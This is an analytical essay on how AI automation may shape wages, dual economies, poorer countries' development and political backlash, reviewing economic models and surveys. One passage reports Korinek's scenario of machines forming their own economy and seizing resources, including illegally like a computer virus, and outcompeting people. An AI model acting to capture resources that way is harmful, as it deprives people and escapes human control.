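In Restrepo's model, the long-run wage does not depend on how the economy gets there, but the path matters a great deal to people working at the time. If AI can already do the tasks and firms are only waiting for enough computing power, total wages rise continuously and workers leave each task gradually as machines take it over.

If there is plenty of computing power and firms are waiting for AI to learn a task, wages can fall suddenly when it does. Suppose the example economy has 3,600 units of computing power but AI can't yet do repairs. Machines do all the paperwork, repairs are scarce, and repair workers earn 120. When AI learns to do repairs, output rises from 24,000 to 40,000, but the wage falls from 120 to 40. Workers still earn twice what they did before AI, but someone who retrained or took out a mortgage relying on the higher wage could be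 in serious trouble.

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), describes a race between automation and capital accumulation. Wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if machines can eventually do every task. Wages may fall sooner if automation outpaces investment and leaves too many people competing for the remaining work.

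Restrepo also leaves out the time people spend looking for new jobs. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) include it in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, which models the years to 2030. In their model, workers displaced from cognitive jobs have to search for work in other occupations. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030 and hardly changes unemployment. They also consider a substantial and an extreme scenario, and treat none of the three as a forecast.

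### If some physical work stays human

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, questions the assumption that machines can do every task at a finite cost. Moravec's paradox is the observation that reasoning is easier for computers than things people do without thinking, such as walking across a cluttered room.

Bara splits work into cognitive and physical tasks, each receiving half of all spending. If machines can never do some essential physical task, workers keep half of national income forever. The share is exactly half because Bara assumes that the elasticity of substitution between the two kinds of work is one. If the elasticity were below one, as the evidence on weak links suggests, the labour share would rise towards 100%.

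If physical work is expensive but not impossible to automate, however, the protection is temporary. In Bara's numerical example, a physical task takes ten million times as much computing power as a cognitive one, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over cognitive work after 11.5 years and start to do physical work after 92 years.

Bara's dates are unreliable because they treat an estimate of how much the world's AI computers can do in a second as their capacity for a year, and assume a workforce of only about 500,000. Correcting only the first error cuts the time until physical automation arrives from 92 years to about six. Also using a world workforce of 3.5 billion raises it to about 50. The labour share would also take longer to vanish, since Restrepo's formula still puts it at about 17% in year 100 of the original example, where Bara puts it at zero. But Bara's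 main conclusion holds. If automating physical work takes a very large but finite amount of computing power, human pay is protected only until computing power catches up.

### Work that people want a person to do

Some work might stay human even if machines could do it just as well. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas defines the relational sector as the part of the economy where customers are partly paying for a person's involvement, as in therapy, teaching, childcare, live performance and hospitality. Starbucks could automate most of its coffee-making, but after trying to run its shops with fewer staff and more machines, it decided this was a mistake and began to hire more baristas.

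Imas expects the sector to grow because people want different things as they get richer. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attribute more than three quarters of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. The Baumol effect would add to the shift toward the sector.

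Imas and Graelin Mandel also tested whether buyers value human work differently. People bid for art prints that came either as a single copy or as one of many. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44%, but raised the value of a print made with AI by only 21%. The experiment supports the idea that AI makes a product seem less exclusive, but art is a likely place to find this effect, and someone who pays extra for a painter's work may not pay extra for a human accountant.

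The economist Philip Trammell shows how powerful this preference could be in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In his example, machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services, but each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. If each person has one unit of human services, labour receives 9% of spending when there is one unit of machine-made goods per person, 52% when there are five and 99% when there are ten. By then, people have so many machine-made goods that another is worth almost nothing to them.

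Yet Trammell thinks the labour share will probably approach zero anyway, for several reasons:

- Other things are scarce too, such as minerals, beaches and historical artefacts. Mining makes up 1.2% of American GDP, while wages in arts, entertainment and recreation make up less than 0.6%.
- Human services take time to enjoy. If machine-made entertainment were better in every respect except its origin, many people would not give up an evening for a human performance even if it were free.
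- Inventors keep creating new goods. Coca-Cola's original drink had more than half of the American soda market in 1940 and now has less than a fifth, because rivals kept developing alternatives. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses and yurts and spend all their extra income on singers, but people invented cars and smartphones.
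- Rich people can compete for status by owning companies instead of paying for human services.

Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, but expects labour to remain a substantial part of rich economies because people will keep wanting things that others cannot have. Trammell expects labour's share to fall to almost nothing in the long run. American history so far fits Trammell's view better. In a study by Joachim Hubmer that both cite, richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods, yet the labour share has fallen as the country has grown richer. Even with a high labour share, the economy could be divided, because a few star performers might earn most of labour's income.

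Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, is more optimistic, arguing that machines cannot do some of this work at all. AI learns from records, which do not contain first-hand experience, such as sensing that a patient who says "I'm fine" is not. Wong assumes that AI has none of this first-hand skill and that in some tasks no amount of book knowledge can replace it. People keep doing those tasks however cheap computing power becomes. A growing share of spending goes to these tasks, and the price of first-hand skill rises until it reaches a limit.

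The result depends on AI's first-hand skill being exactly zero. In the model, each task goes to whichever producer gives more output for the money, so if AI had even a trace of the skill, it would take over all these tasks once computing power became cheap enough. A machine also probably doesn't need to have felt something to respond to it well, since video and patient records may reveal distress that a tired doctor misses. Wong's theory is therefore a good reason to expect such work to be automated late, but a weak reason to expect it to stay human forever.

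### When checking becomes the scarce work

People might also keep a role because somebody has to check what machines produce. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026), the cost of automating a task falls as computing power grows, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens.

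Suppose 100 inspectors can each check ten reports a day, or 1,000 in total. If machines go from writing 2,000 reports a day to 200,000, the share the inspectors can check falls from half to 0.5%. If customers accept only verified reports, the inspectors become the bottleneck and their pay should rise. "Verification tax" is Frey's term for an early form of this cost.

Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to use AI's work without checking it, because the firm keeps the savings while other people bear much of the risk. They call the result a "hollow economy", in which measured output rises sharply but much of it does not do what people wanted. In their "augmented economy", investment in checking keeps pace with AI, and people can safely use far more of what machines produce.

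The supply of people who can check AI's work could shrink just as demand for them grows. People learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that stops hiring junior staff also stops training future experts. This is a real concern because hiring of young workers has fallen in AI-exposed occupations. Experts also weaken their own position when they record what they know, because firms can use those records to train AI.

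Checking can protect workers only while people still do it. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI checkers may share the blind spots of the systems they check. But this is not always a problem, since software can check a mathematical proof and a crash test can check a car design. In Restrepo's model, checking is another task that machines can do with a finite amount of computing power, so it would pay well only until machines could do it. Even before then, it might employ few people.

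### Two economies side by side

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, imagined a more extreme split, in which machines form an economy of their own. Korinek treated both people and machines as entities that use resources to maintain themselves, such as food for people and electricity for machines, and contribute labour in return. Both depend on a resource in fixed supply, such as land. Unproductive machines take resources from people, while more productive ones add enough output to support more people than before.

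This framework does not require people. Machines could make goods for other machines, and Korinek concluded that an economy "of the machines by the machines for the machines" is possible. Machines might gain control of resources legally, by accumulating wealth faster than people, or illegally, as a computer virus takes over other people's computers. If land and energy ran short, machines could outcompete people for them.

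Korinek saw early signs of this split. According to the Darden School of Business, Korinek estimated that the economy of artificial agents had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade, while the human economy had almost stagnated. But Korinek's most tangible examples of such agents were companies such as Google and Facebook. People own these companies and buy what they sell, so their growth shows that technology firms were pulling ahead, not that machines had an economy of their own. Software can now carry out long tasks by itself, which makes a separate machine economy less remote. Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey how AI agents might deal with people and with each other, and treat the institutions they would need as an open question.

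The models with AGI therefore imply a fast automated sector alongside a slower human one. This split differs from Lewis's dual economy on all three tests of whether a divide is real.

| Test | Lewis's model | Restrepo's model | A lasting human sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the gap last? | Only until surplus labour runs out | Yes, and it widens as computing power grows | Yes in output per worker, but pay may keep up |
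| Can workers cross? | Yes, by taking factory jobs | Moving to automated work does not let them share in growth | The automated sector has few jobs to offer |
| How large is the lagging side? | Most workers at first, then fewer | All workers, with a shrinking share of income | Nearly all workers, perhaps with a large share of income |

In Lewis's model, farm incomes set a minimum for factory pay, and that minimum rises once the farms run out of surplus workers. In Restrepo's model, the cost of computing power sets a maximum for pay. Neither Restrepo's model nor Schlogl and Sumner's has a turning point like the one in Lewis's.

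Restrepo's economy is still not dual by one common test, because workers with the same skills earn the same everywhere and moving them between sectors would not raise output. The lasting gap is between people who own computing power and people who do not. In the example with 3,600 units, income from computing power is 36,000 and the 100 workers' wages total 4,000. If the workers owned equal shares of the computing power, each would receive 400, of which 40 would be wages. If one worker owned it all, that worker would receive 36,040 and the other 99 would receive 40 each.

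## Dual economies in and between poorer countries

Poorer countries own little of the computing power that earns most of the income in Restrepo's model, and many of them were dual economies long before AI. In Bolivia, Peru and Honduras, more than two thirds of workers are informal. AI could change how many people work in the formal and informal sectors, and how far poorer countries trail richer ones.

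### Cheaper AI and informal work

In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, Gabriel Montes-Rojas, Fernando Toledo and Juan Manuel Rodriguez Repeti model how a fall in the world price of AI affects informal work. In their model, formal firms use machinery, staff and imported AI to make goods that can be traded internationally. Informal workers have no equipment and sell things that people buy locally, such as street food or repairs. Each extra informal worker adds less output than the one before, so doubling their number raises output by only 57%.

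The effect on formal jobs depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution between AI and staff. Suppose AI accounts for a tenth of what a firm spends on AI and staff together. If the price of AI falls by 10%, the combined cost falls by 1%. To do the same work, the firm then needs 1.5% fewer staff if the elasticity is 1.5, and 0.8% fewer if it is 0.8. But lower costs also bring in more work. If work grows by 1.35%, the firm cuts its staff by about 0.15% in the first case and adds about 0.55% in the second.

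When firms spend a fixed sum on AI and staff, a 1% fall in cost brings exactly 1% more work, so the threshold elasticity is one. In the full model, cheaper AI also encourages firms to buy machinery, which makes their staff more productive and raises the threshold to about 1.35. The threshold rises to about 1.88 if households switch readily between formal and informal goods.

The economists simulated a 1% fall in the price of AI, about half of which reverses within seven quarters. The table adds up the changes over 20 quarters, in thousandths.

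| | AI replaces formal staff (elasticity 1.5) | AI complements formal staff (elasticity 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

These effects are tiny. If the results are read as proportions, formal employment falls by an average of about five jobs per million. Language-model prices have fallen by nearly 80% since early 2024, which is about 160 times the price fall in the model when both are measured in logarithms, as the model does. A fall that large would still leave formal employment only about 0.1% below its starting level on average, although a lasting price fall would have a larger effect than one that fades.

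Informal employment grows faster than formal employment in both columns, so cheaper AI makes this economy slightly more informal whether or not it replaces staff. Pay also rises in both. In the model, cheaper AI raises the value of an extra formal worker whenever the elasticity is below 2.5. Formal employment still shrinks at an elasticity of 1.5 because richer households spend more on informal goods. This raises informal pay, so workers leave formal jobs for better pay rather than being displaced in the way people fear.

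That result depends on the assumption that wages are equal across the two sectors, so in the model a clerk who becomes a street vendor loses nothing. The model economy is not dual by the usual test, because one more worker adds the same amount in each sector. Real informal workers usually produce less and lack legal protection, so the model probably understates the harm when formal jobs disappear. It also assumes a single household that pools all income, and the economists acknowledge that it cannot show which workers gain or lose. Their breakdown of income is hard to reconcile with the table. In the complementary case, informal work contributes less in the breakdown, even though informal employment and pay both rise.

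Nobody has directly estimated the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour in Latin America. The economists consider values from 0.8 to 1.6 plausible on indirect evidence. Estimates for ordinary machinery in American factories are 0.5 to 0.7. Values that low would put the region on the favourable side of the threshold, but AI may replace office staff more easily than machinery replaces factory workers.

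Informal workers have little contact with AI. The International Labour Organization and the World Bank estimate that generative AI could affect 26% to 38% of jobs in the region, automate 2% to 5% and raise productivity in 8% to 14%. Formal workers are much more exposed to both effects. About 17 million of the jobs that could benefit belong to people without adequate digital access. AI is therefore unlikely to take informal workers' jobs or to help them catch up with formal workers.

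### Why moving into factories may no longer be enough

In Lewis's model, a dual economy closes its divide as workers move into a more productive sector. Margaret McMillan and Dani Rodrik found that between 1990 and 2005, workers in Latin America and Africa moved, on balance, from more productive sectors to less productive ones. Factories in both regions became more productive, but partly by shedding workers, many of whom ended up in less productive jobs. In Asia, the movement of workers between sectors raised growth.

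Suppose 20 of a country's 100 workers are in factories and produce 30 each, while the other 80 produce 10 each. Average output is 14. Imports then force the factories to modernise and cut their workforce to 12, who produce 40 each. Output per factory worker has risen by a third, but the country's average has fallen to 13.6 because the eight workers who left the factories now produce 10 each instead of 30. This growth-reducing structural change is not inevitable, since McMillan and Rodrik later found that the pattern in Africa had reversed after 2000.

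World Bank economist Liu reports in *Generative AI: Catalyst for Growth or Harbinger of Premature De-Professionalization?* (2024) that factory jobs peaked at around 30% of employment in high-income countries but at only about 20% in upper-middle-income countries, which also reached their peak at lower incomes. In even poorer countries, Liu writes, people who leave farming mostly go straight into shops, restaurants and personal services. Between 1950 and 2010, output per worker in those services grew by only 0.4% a year in low- and lower-middle-income countries, compared with 1.5% in farming. A farm worker who opens a market stall may earn more immediately, but moves into a sector where productivity grows more slowly.

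AI could make it even harder for poorer countries to grow through manufacturing if it makes robots cheap and capable. Low wages attract factories only while factories need many workers. A company that can run a clothing plant with 20 technicians has less reason to build it in Ethiopia rather than near its customers.

### Exported services

India and the Philippines found another route by selling software, accounting and customer support to richer countries. That work is now highly exposed to AI. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) calculate in *AI Meets Trade* that the five industries most exposed to AI, including finance and IT, provide nearly 30% of India's exports. Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues (2025) find in *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* that both countries also use AI chatbots more, relative to the size of their economies, than rich countries do.

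Whether heavy AI use protects these exporters depends on how fast their rivals improve. In Liu's model, a small country accepts world prices and exports a service only if its workers earn more from it than from their next best occupation. Suppose an hour's work in one country produces either four sacks of grain or two sets of accounts, and a set of accounts sells for 2.2 sacks. Accounting earns 4.4 sacks an hour, so the country exports accounts. AI then halves the world price to 1.1 sacks. If local accountants produce no more than before, they earn 2.2 sacks an hour and switch to growing grain. If AI doubles their output too, they still earn 4.4 sacks and the exports continue. The accountants have to improve about as fast as the world's best, though they can remain less productive.

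Liu expects employment in high-skill services (computing, finance and professional work) to follow the same pattern as factory employment, peaking at a smaller share of workers and at a lower income level. Liu calls this "premature de-professionalization". In the simulations, demand for these services grows with income, but AI reduces the number of people needed to supply them. Income gains are modest unless AI spreads widely.

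| What AI changes in Liu's closed economy | Rise in real income after 100 years |
|---|---|
| Productivity grows 50% faster, in high-skill services only | 2.4% |
| Productivity grows faster in every sector | 19% |
| Productivity grows faster everywhere, and new products change what people want | 28% |

The forecast for jobs may be too pessimistic. Without AI, high-skill services in the model peak at about 8% of employment, yet they reached about 20% in the United States. Liu attributes part of the difference to American exports. The model also leaves out purchases between businesses, which account for much of the demand for lawyers, accountants and programmers.

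Liu warns most strongly that countries slow to adopt AI could become trapped as exporters of farm goods and minerals. But in the model, a country that exports only farm goods becomes richer when the services it imports get cheaper. Its income falls over time only if its farms improve much more slowly than the world's. The main loss would be the factory and office jobs that are never created, and the skills people would have learned in them.

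High-skill services account for at most 3% of employment even in India and the Philippines, compared with 13% to 20% in high-income countries. If AI eliminated a third of these jobs, the rest of the economy would have to absorb only about 1% of all workers. The damage would be greater for the growing number of graduates who expect such jobs, and for countries that rely on the foreign currency they earn by exporting these services.

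### How much the OECD expects countries to gain

Chaar and colleagues estimate a country's gain from AI by multiplying how many firms adopt it, how much of the country's work it can help with, and how much it improves each task. They find no clear evidence that the gain per task differs between rich and poor countries, but the other two factors differ a lot. The poorest countries have far more farming and far fewer office jobs, which alone makes their potential gain about 40% smaller than that of high-income countries. People there also use ChatGPT about a tenth as much. If firms' adoption differed by the same factor, the poorest countries' gain would be about 6% of that of high-income countries.

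Several obstacles keep adoption low, and some would stop people from using AI at all.

| | Low-income countries | Lower-middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| People with electricity | 47% | 91% |
| People with no formal schooling | 59% | 32% |
| Rural people covered by 4G mobile networks | 17% | 87% |
| A year of ChatGPT Plus, as a share of average income | About 25% | About 10% |

Cost is the easiest of these barriers to overcome. A cheap model can complete a standard set of test questions for about €20 and score 52%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 costs more than €900 and scores 69%. Language is a harder barrier, as Claude's accuracy in mid-2025 was 21% to 54% lower in Yoruba, a major West African language, than in English.

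Filippucci and colleagues add trade, which lets a country benefit from AI it does not use itself. Their model links 45 industries in 76 countries. They assume that AI improves the tasks it can help with by 30%, and they consider three scenarios in which it spreads as slowly as electricity did, at the pace of computers and the internet, or as fast as mobile phones. The table shows how much AI adds to annual growth in income per person over ten years, from the slowest scenario to the fastest.

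| Countries | Added growth, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Luxembourg, Switzerland, United States | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| China, India | 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Indonesia, South Africa | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Mexico, Colombia | 0.03 to 0.2 |

By these estimates, the United States would move 4% to 10% further ahead of Mexico in a decade. This divergence is small next to existing gaps, since income per person in lower-middle-income countries is about a twentieth of that in high-income ones. India's place near the top depends on a high assumed rate of adoption, and the adoption figures for Latin America are estimated from skills and infrastructure rather than surveys. The researchers do not publish results for the poorest countries.

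Adoption explains more of the difference than the mix of industries. If every country adopted AI as widely as the United States, output per worker in even the country that gains least would grow by an extra 0.7 points a year instead of 0.1. In a summary of the work, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues report that the typical OECD country would gain only about 0.03 points a year if it alone did not adopt AI, because its exporters would have to match lower world prices without having lower costs.

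The model assumes that AI suppliers compete and pass their savings on to buyers. If a few suppliers could set high prices instead, countries that import AI would gain less.

### How a delay becomes a gap

The OECD's scenarios assume AI remains a useful tool. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, considers what would happen if machines took over nearly all work in the leading economies. The essay's author makes grants to speed up growth in poorer countries.

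If a country follows the same income path as the leader but some years behind, the income gap between them equals the leader's growth over those years. The same delay therefore produces a much larger gap when the leader grows fast.

| Leader's annual growth | Leader's income as a multiple of the follower's, 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 20-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
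| 10% | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 18% | 2.3 | 5.2 | 27 |

In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, leading economies automate fully over 15 years, their growth rises to 18% a year, and poorer countries follow ten years behind. After 25 years, people in low- and middle-income countries outside China would be far richer than they are now, but their average income would be about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. Each year cut from the delay would be worth $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of what the world produces in a year.

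The delay arises partly because automation pays off later where wages are low. In the essay's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but not in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000. If the cost of robots halves every three years, it takes about 15 years longer to fall to $2,000 than to $65,000. Poorer countries also have less reliable electricity, fewer experienced managers and higher interest rates.

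The 18% growth rate, which matters most, comes from a model by Korinek and Suh and requires machines to do physical as well as office work. In Jones and Tonetti's simulation of AI as a continuation of past automation, growth rises only to 2.5%, and a ten-year delay would widen the gap by only about 5%. The author concedes that the argument matters much less without robots.

The ten-year delay is a more reasonable guess, though an uncertain one. Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that the internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones. But wide use comes later than first arrival. Smartphones took about 15 years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa, and they are much cheaper than robots. However, a fixed delay doesn't account for rising wages. If pay in Lilongwe tripled, robots would become worthwhile there almost five years sooner.

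The assumption that poorer countries will eventually follow the same path as richer ones is probably too optimistic. In 1800, income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali, and it is now about 25 times. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the essay, argues that many countries never finished adopting electricity or computers. The countries that did catch up often began by using low wages to win export orders, then reinvested the proceeds. Automation could prevent other countries from starting this way.

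If growth in the leading countries then fell back to 2%, the gap from a ten-year delay would shrink from 5.2 to 1.2 within a decade, as the followers went through the fast growth the leaders had already had. The gap would last only if the leaders kept growing fast or the followers stopped catching up partway.

The same arithmetic applies within a country. A bank in Nairobi might be two years behind the world's leading firms and a nearby farm 20 years behind. If the leaders' output per worker grew by 5% a year because of AI, the bank's lead over the farm would eventually be 2.4 times what it is today. Chaar and colleagues see such a split beginning in Africa, where a few service-based cities are becoming centres of digital innovation while most of the countryside lacks basic infrastructure.

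### The case for catching up

The optimistic case is that AI could spread in poorer countries as mobile phones did. Many firms in developing countries adopted mobiles without ever relying much on landlines, and anyone with a phone and a signal can now reach a chatbot. Some AI tools need even less infrastructure. The Tumaini app diagnoses banana diseases for Colombian farmers without an internet connection, and battery-powered X-ray machines with AI serve remote areas of South Sudan and Tajikistan.

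Skipping a stage of technology has worked better for communication than for production. Chaar and colleagues cite a World Bank study in which firms that lacked computers and internet access did not jump straight to advanced automation. A food factory can't easily automate its packaging line before it has reliable power, digital records and staff who know how to maintain the equipment. AI seems to follow the same pattern, since firms that adopt it tend to already use other digital tools.

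AI might help more by standing in for scarce experts. A Nigerian company that cannot find enough chemical engineers could use AI to help run a plant, and extra expertise is worth more where experts are rare. In the Kenyan experiment, though, AI advice hurt the businesses that were already struggling. Chaar and colleagues also doubt that AI lets people with little education do highly skilled jobs. The evidence that AI helps weaker workers comes mostly from studies of people who already had the basic skills for their occupation.

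About 75% of workers in low-income countries are under 40, and young people take up new technology faster. Chaar and colleagues estimate that this raises adoption by only 5% to 10%, far too little to offset the lack of schooling and electricity. AI tutoring could eventually do more. Trials suggest that it can teach cheaply where teachers and materials are scarce, and that weaker pupils often gain most. But a child who learns to read with it today will not start work for a decade or more, and pupils who let AI do their homework may learn less.

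Trade helps sooner. Foreign AI lowers the price of imported software, finance and medicines, and Filippucci and colleagues estimate that these savings account for up to half of the total gain in Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe. Firms may also learn from their suppliers. A strong learning effect would roughly triple Mexico's gain, but the researchers chose that strength for illustration, and estimates based on patents suggest a much smaller boost.

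Slow progress in robotics would also favour poorer countries. If AI made office work cheap but left physical work to people, clothes, furniture and food would become more expensive relative to software and legal advice. Countries with many young workers could export those goods and import the cheap services, so the Baumol effect would operate across borders. Coefficient Giving expects that even if robots arrived within 15 years, demand would grow for tourism and for the minerals and energy needed to build and run the machines. But these industries would employ few of the people now leaving farming.

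## What a lasting divide could do to political stability

A lasting divide between frontier and lagging sectors could strain a democracy in three ways. People who lose out may riot or vote for radical parties. People who do well may stop supporting public services they rarely use. A government that gets little of its revenue from workers may have less reason to care what they want. There is good evidence of a backlash against earlier machines, but much less about how voters react to AI. The fear that governments will stop needing workers is still mostly a prediction.

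### Threshing machines and robots

Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, studied riots by English farm labourers. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019), in *We Were The Robots*, and Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, studied how industrial robots affected elections. All three teams compared places with more machines to places with fewer, and none studied modern AI.

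| | Threshing machines in England and Wales | Robots in Western Europe | Robots in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 1830–32 | 1993–2016 | 2012–16 |
| Places compared | 9,674 parishes | Voting districts in 14 countries | 3,108 counties |
| Political outcome | Riots | Radical-right vote, 5.7% on average | Republican gain between the 2012 and 2016 presidential elections |
| Estimated effect | 26.1% of parishes with machines had a riot, against 13.6% of those without | Vote 1.8 points higher for one standard deviation more exposure to robots | Gain about 0.9 points larger in a county with high exposure (75th percentile) than in one with low exposure (25th) |

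Labourers threshed grain by hand to separate it from its husks, and this work provided up to half of their winter income. A horse-powered threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive. From 1830, labourers set fires, looted, attacked the authorities and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Caprettini and Voth located the machines mainly from farm advertisements in 60 regional newspapers.

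Parishes with threshing machines may have differed from the others in many ways, and farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared riots. Caprettini and Voth addressed both problems by comparing parishes with different soil. Early machines could profitably thresh only wheat, which English farmers preferred to grow on light soil. Parishes with light soil had more machines and more riots, although they had not had more unrest before 1830.

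The main objection is that wheat parishes may have been more prone to unrest for other reasons, such as needing more workers in summer than in winter. Recorded unrest was rare before 1830, so data from earlier years are a weak test of this. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The soil method implies that each extra machine caused more than six riots, when the average parish had 0.3. Missing records of machines probably explain much of this high estimate. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them. If the records include about one machine in nine, the true effect would be closer to 0.7 riots per machine.

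Other work nearby seems to have reduced the unrest. In the half of parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the rest. Labourers who could leave for a factory had less reason to riot. Caprettini and Voth call this result suggestive, because they could not use the soil method on the smaller groups, but it fits the idea that a dual economy is more dangerous when workers can't move between its sectors.

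The European researchers faced a different problem because automation changes people's jobs. A man who would once have built cars may now wait tables, and a survey that recorded only his current job would miss his loss. Anelli and colleagues used employment records from before the spread of robots to estimate which occupations a person of a given age, sex, education and region would probably have entered. They combined these estimates with measures of how easily machines could do the work in each occupation and how fast the person's country was installing robots.

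When Anelli and colleagues used expert scores to judge the threat to each occupation, one standard deviation more exposure raised the chance of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points. That is a large effect, since the baseline chance was 4.8%, according to Inkstick Media (2022). The effect fell to 1.3 points when they used workers' own opinions instead. Exposed people were also less likely to have a permanent contract, less satisfied with democracy and less confident that they could influence politics.

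Although left-wing parties offer more redistribution, Anelli and colleagues found no gain for them and some sign of losses for the mainstream left. They suggest that these voters no longer believed promises of compensation, while nationalists offered to "take back control" and restore an older way of life. Stanig also suspects that weaker unions played a part, because unions used to connect factory workers to left-wing parties.

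The main objection to the European study is that its exposure measure relies partly on education. Less educated people may vote for the radical right because of their views on immigration or national identity, regardless of how robots affect their job prospects. In the later *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021), the effect remains after accounting for nativism, worries about status, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. Attitudes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, but in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig describes automation as one of many causes of radical right support.

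Frey and colleagues estimated how many votes Donald Trump would have lost in each county in the 2016 American election if robots had spread more slowly after 2011. By their estimates, if the increase in robots had been 95% smaller, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, and with them the presidency.

Clinton's victory in this calculation depends on Pennsylvania, which she wins by 0.01% of the vote, or roughly 600 ballots, a margin far too small for the method to detect. The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have changed. Factories without new robots might have lost more business to foreign rivals. As a check, Frey and colleagues used robot adoption in Europe to isolate the effect of technology, but the estimates became too imprecise to be useful when they compared only counties within the same state. Robots probably helped Trump, but the study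 cannot establish that they made him president.

### What people think about AI and jobs

Robots mainly replaced factory workers, while AI has so far mainly affected office work and young graduates. The political reaction to AI may therefore come from different people and favour different parties.

Americans have become more worried about AI, but the timing depends on the question. According to Pew Research Center data in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and was again 52% in June 2026. The share who were more excited than concerned halved, from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

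Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers fear technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. In an October 2026 survey of more than 7,300 adults, people expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*). Many Americans therefore already expect something like a dual economy.

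More people fear for jobs in general than for their own. In a 2023 Pew survey, 62% expected AI to have a major effect on workers over the next 20 years, but only 28% expected one on themselves. Fear can also spread before jobs are lost. *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (Brown and Rothschild, 2026) suggests that worry about AI may already be lowering Americans' confidence, even if AI is not yet taking their jobs.

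Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are. In September 2026, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The question covered all kinds of risk, not just economic ones, and Democrats may also distrust a technology whose backers are close to a Republican president. Even so, a party that campaigned against AI would find more worried voters on the left than the robot studies imply.

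The workers most exposed to AI may not feel like losers. In Western Europe, they tend to expect AI to make them more productive and better paid. People in exposed occupations are also less likely to support redistribution, the left or the populist right. However, these people already have jobs in those occupations. Graduates whom no frontier firm has hired might react very differently, and they would not be counted as exposed because they work in other occupations.

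Disappointment could matter politically even among people who never lose a job. *Downward Mobility and Far-Right Party Support* examines whether people in 11 Western European countries vote differently when their occupation has a lower status than their parents' did. A lawyer's daughter who ends up working in a call centre has moved down in this sense, whether the cause was AI, a recession or bad luck.

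Opposition to data centres is more concrete, but it is weaker evidence of a backlash over jobs. Neighbours object to how much power, water and land the buildings use. In November 2025, after a campaign about rising bills, voters in Georgia, a centre of the construction boom, elected Democrats to replace two Republicans on the commission that regulates electricity prices. People in the frontier sector pay electricity bills too, so this kind of anger can unite voters from both sides of the divide.

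People who lose out may also give up on politics instead of rebelling. The political scientist González-Rostani argues that economic uncertainty can convince people that they don't matter politically. This fits the low confidence that Anelli and colleagues found among people exposed to robots. Elections would then look calm while the lagging sector lost influence, and better-off voters would find it easier to ignore that sector.

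### When the winners stop paying

Temin explains America's divide as much by politics as by economics. In his account, the upper sector of finance, technology and electronics plans for itself and ignores the needs of the low-wage majority. Its members are unwilling to pay for schools, health care and infrastructure they do not use, even when the whole economy would benefit. Schools then no longer prepare poor children for better jobs, which makes the divide harder to cross.

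An upper sector that makes up 30% of adults can outvote the low-wage majority if low-wage adults are less likely to vote and disagree among themselves. Suppose a town has 30 upper-sector adults and 70 low-wage adults. If everyone votes in their own financial interest, a tax to improve schools passes by 70 votes to 30. If only 80% of the upper sector and 40% of the low-wage sector vote, it still passes by 28 to 24. But if three of those 28 low-wage voters oppose the tax, it fails by 27 to 25.

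Temin thinks race divides people in the low-wage sector. Black Americans make up less than 14% of the population, so they would be less than a fifth of that sector even if all of them belonged to it. Yet opponents of public spending have often presented it as a benefit for black people, which hides how much poor white people would gain. Temin adds that the richest 1% have disproportionate influence within the upper sector and would rather pay lower taxes than deal with social problems.

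Wealthier voters can also withdraw from shared public services without winning a vote. Much of the money for American schools comes from local taxes, so a family that moves to a rich suburb can pay for good schools there and contribute little to those in the city.

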